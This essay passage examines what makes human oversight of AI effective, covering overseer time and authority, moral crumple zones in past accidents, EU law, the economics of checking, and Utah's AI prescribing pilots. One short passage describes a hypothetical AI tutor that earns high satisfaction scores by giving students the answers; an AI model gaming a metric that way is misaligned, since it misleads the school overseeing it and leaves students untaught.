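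This assumes that she is as good at hard cases as at ordinary ones. If she reads only 40 difficult scans in every 1,000, she will have far less practice than doctors have today, as Bainbridge would have predicted. A hospital that relied on her would need to measure whether she still helped, both regularly and whenever it installed a better AI.

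## What makes human oversight effective rather than nominal?

A doctor who is good at spotting an AI's mistakes will still miss them if her hospital gives her no time to look. In most experiments on accuracy, people have a clear task, the relevant file and nothing to lose by disagreeing with the machine. Overseers at work often lack these conditions, so their approval can become a formality even when they are capable of catching the machine's mistakes.

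### What an overseer needs

A person who oversees an AI needs five things to be able to change what happens:

- information about the case itself, as well as the AI's answer;
- enough competence to recognise a mistake, including some knowledge of how the AI tends to fail;
- time to look;
- authority to refuse, so that the decision stops if she says no;
- no penalty for refusing, so that disagreeing costs her no more than agreeing.

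If a reviewer lacks time, competence or authority, the others can be useless. A doctor who approves two hundred prescriptions in a four-hour morning has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to check a skin cream, but not a new drug for a patient who already takes nine, however much competence and authority the doctor has.

Employers can easily penalise staff for rejecting an algorithm's recommendation, even if they don't mean to. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions agencies that make staff justify any override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless overrides, but if agreeing takes one click and refusing takes half an hour, a tired social worker will probably agree. An agency could narrow this gap in effort by also requiring written reasons for a random selection of the cases where staff agree.

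To find out whether people are really checking an AI's work, an employer could plant known mistakes and count how many they catch. Airports do this with security staff, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Counting how often people disagree with the AI is a poor test. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a careful overseer will nearly always agree with it, and so will one who has stopped reading. Yet according to Green, guidance from British and EU regulators warns that a decision may count as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

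### Blame without control

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that operators of automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Such an operator is a *moral crumple zone* because she protects the technology, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When there is a responsibility gap, meaning nobody can fairly be blamed, people may blame whoever was nearest.

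During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so they had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming "human error".

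In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two fairly young pilots in control who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose, although a pilot has to lower it to recover from a stall. At the steepest angles, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea only four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

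In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

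These operators did make mistakes. The Uber driver was looking down, and Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to save the plane. She objects that the people who designed the controls, postponed the repairs or turned off the brakes got less blame than their share of control justified. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens. She also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the story reached the press, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer.

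### How an oversight rule can protect a bad system

Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm even when no accident occurs. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

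He argues that most evidence suggests people cannot reliably correct algorithms in the way these policies require. In his view, the promise of correction still reassures the public, so a government can adopt an algorithm that it would never have dared to use without human oversight.

Green uses the case of Eric Loomis as an example. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed risk scores in sentencing because judges remain free to disregard them, and it reasoned that Loomis would have received the same sentence without one. Green replies that a score that never changes a sentence is pointless. If it does change sentences, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough, and the judge's freedom to ignore it doesn't answer that question.

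Human oversight also lets an agency take credit for an automated system while blaming its staff for the system's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praises the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, but calls it only a "second opinion" when people object to it.

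The evidence that people correct algorithms badly is strong but not uniform. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were, and American judges have often overruled recommendations to release defendants, treating Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. But Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

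He would therefore require an agency, before using an algorithm, to explain in writing why it suits the decision, give evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and win public approval. This seems much better than assuming that a person will help. It would be slow, though, and an agency may need to run a trial to get the evidence.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

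The article does not specify how much a person has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. A bank could try to avoid the rule by paying a clerk to approve whatever the computer recommends.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. Under the ruling, having a clerk at the bank does not settle whether the decision was automated. But the court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly, so a bank whose clerks reject one recommendation in ten cannot be sure whether its reliance is enough to count.

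Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

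Together, the two articles cover information, competence and authority. "Support" could include enough time, but this isn't explicit in the Act. Neither article protects an overseer whose boss resents her refusals, or sets the share of mistakes she must catch for her oversight to be effective. The Act is more exact about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

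The rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws will now apply from 2 August 2028.

### When checking becomes the scarce work

The doctor with 72 seconds per patient may be an early example of a general shortage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that machines will produce far more than people can afford to check, because their output grows with computing power while checking depends on human hours and experience. In its model, a company automates a task when the machine costs less than a worker's wage. Whether anyone then checks the result depends on whether checking costs less than the company is willing to spend on it. The cost is

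cost of checking = wage × time until a mistake shows ÷ experience.

The time in this formula is mostly how long a mistake can do harm before anyone discovers it, rather than time spent reading. The checker remains answerable for the mistake throughout that period. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, but an investor in a new company may wait ten years to learn whether she was right. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

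The two costs divide work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Finding a mathematical proof |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a huge program that nobody can read line by line |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Mending a leak in an old house |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing which new company to back |

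The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one because a company saves the wages at once, while other people may suffer much of the harm from a mistake years later. The paper compares this to the complex mortgage investments that banks sold before the 2008 crash. It also describes an AI tutor that scores well on student satisfaction because it gives away the answers. The school would see excellent satisfaction scores until the students had to work without the tutor.

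Making companies pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to spend more on checking. Insurance could also help, because insurers want to know the risk before they cover a machine. In February 2026, the voice company ElevenLabs launched an insured AI agent after adversarial tests gave insurers a way to estimate its failure rate.

The paper disagrees with Restrepo, who thinks people's work would not be missed after AGI, and argues that people would be missed as checkers. This argument depends on machines being unable to do the checking, and the paper warns that an AI checking a similar AI may share its blind spots. The concern is reasonable, but the paper's model assumes a heavy overlap in errors without measuring it. Companies can use different models to check one another, and a proof-checking program does not share a language model's weaknesses. People can also share a machine's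 blind spots.

### Whether checking is a good job, and who would learn it

Checking could give people much of what the retired nurse lost. A checker who catches a dangerous prescription has used her skill, and a patient is better off because she came to work. But she may have to read hundreds of correct prescriptions first, and some people would find that hard to bear for thirty years.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that experts will earn money as "liability underwriters", who look for hidden risks in a machine's work and answer for it if it fails. This could be a respectable profession if the experts actually check the work. An engineer who refuses to sign the plans for a bridge until someone redoes a calculation is providing effective oversight. If she signs forty sets of plans a day without reading them, she is a well-paid "moral crumple zone", someone employed to take the blame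 when something fails.

Experts who oversee AI may also eliminate their own jobs, because each correction they make gives the AI an example it can learn from. The paper calls this the "codifier's curse". Experts as a group might do better to keep their knowledge to themselves, but any one expert who refuses to sell it will probably see a competitor sell something similar.

New experts are a further problem, because people usually learn to judge work by doing it. In a simple version of the paper's model, the experience people have in the long run is

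experience = (routine work + simulated practice) ÷ rate of forgetting.

If there is no simulated practice and machines take over four fifths of the routine work, experience eventually falls to a fifth of its old level, and checking costs five times as much at the same wage. The paper calls this the "missing junior loop". It cites a study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, mainly where companies used AI to replace work rather than assist with it. It also cites research on robotic surgery, where trainees got so little practice that they had to find unofficial ways to learn.

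The paper's main remedy is simulation. A trainee radiologist could read thousands of old scans whose outcomes are known, including rare cases she might otherwise wait years to see. But the paper acknowledges that machines can also learn any task people can simulate perfectly. Simulation is therefore better for teaching what the AI may soon know than for preparing radiologists for surprises, which are when a hospital most needs a person.

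Hospitals could also keep some real work for trainees so that there are experts later. But each hospital would be tempted to leave this burden to the others, since a doctor trained at one can take a job at another. The solution would probably require public funding or a rule that applies to all hospitals.

### Five ways to arrange a check

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a day and gets 10 of them wrong. If a doctor has to approve every prescription, each patient has some protection before taking the drug. But at 72 seconds each, the approvals take 20 hours of doctors' time a day, and it is hard for doctors to stay attentive when only one prescription in a hundred is wrong.

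A doctor who checks a random 100 instead needs only two hours, or can spend much longer on each. On average, her sample will include one of the 10 mistakes, so nine patients will still get the wrong prescription. Sampling is a good way to measure how often the AI fails, which helps later patients if the hospital acts on the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes sampling as inevitable once machines produce more than experts can read.

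The AI can also escalate cases in which it has low confidence. This puts the doctor's time where it is most likely to help, as it did with the 40 uncertain scans. But nobody sees the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, so a hospital that uses escalation should also check a random sample of the cases the AI did not escalate.

Alternatively, the doctor can decide first, and the AI can act as a second reader that points out disagreements. She keeps her skills, trainees get practice, and she forms her opinion independently. Green considers this one of the more promising ideas, because experiments have found that deciding first can improve how people use an algorithm's advice. However, it saves the doctor no time, and she may cling to her first answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before consulting the AI scored slightly lower than those who saw its answer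 first.

The cheapest form of human oversight is to let the machine decide and give people a right of appeal. That may be adequate for a parking fine, which a city can refund. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know their rights or can't afford to use them. People also won't appeal a decision they don't realise is wrong, such as an incorrect prescription.

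Prior human approval makes most sense where a mistake would cause serious, irreversible harm. Where mistakes are mild and easy to notice, reviewing a sample of decisions and allowing appeals may be enough.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying several of these arrangements in sequence. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to new patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

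The numbers 100 and 500 limit what the state can learn. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100, the chance that the first 100 patients include no such mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

By the 500th patient, the chance of having seen no serious mistakes is below 1%. But if the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is still a 61% chance that the first 500 include none. The reviews are therefore likely to reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one, even if the physicians notice every mistake. That may be an acceptable risk with acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm.

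It is harder to accept in Utah's older pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for diabetes, depression and high blood pressure. Descriptions of its safeguards differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that they check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and then a random sample of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would average little more than one per drug.

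In April, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every prescription renewal before it went to a pharmacy. That addresses the concern about the first phase, but the board objected to letting the AI act alone later.

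In those later phases, a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber on each prescription, according to Drug Topics (2026), so she could be answerable for a decision she never saw, much like the operators Elish describes. Doctronic has acknowledged that it is liable for problems along with its physicians, and it says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether a company in this position is responsible as a doctor would be.

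Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months. It says that relief from the usual rules is not an endorsement of the company's AI, though patients may well take it as one. People the AI physically harms can still sue under any law the agreement does not waive.

By Green's standard, Utah deserves some credit for starting with close review and collecting evidence before relaxing it. But the number of patients treated is a poor reason to relax the review unless the physicians found few mistakes and would have noticed any others. If Nolla replaces its model after the 500th patient, the state will know little about how safely the new one prescribes.
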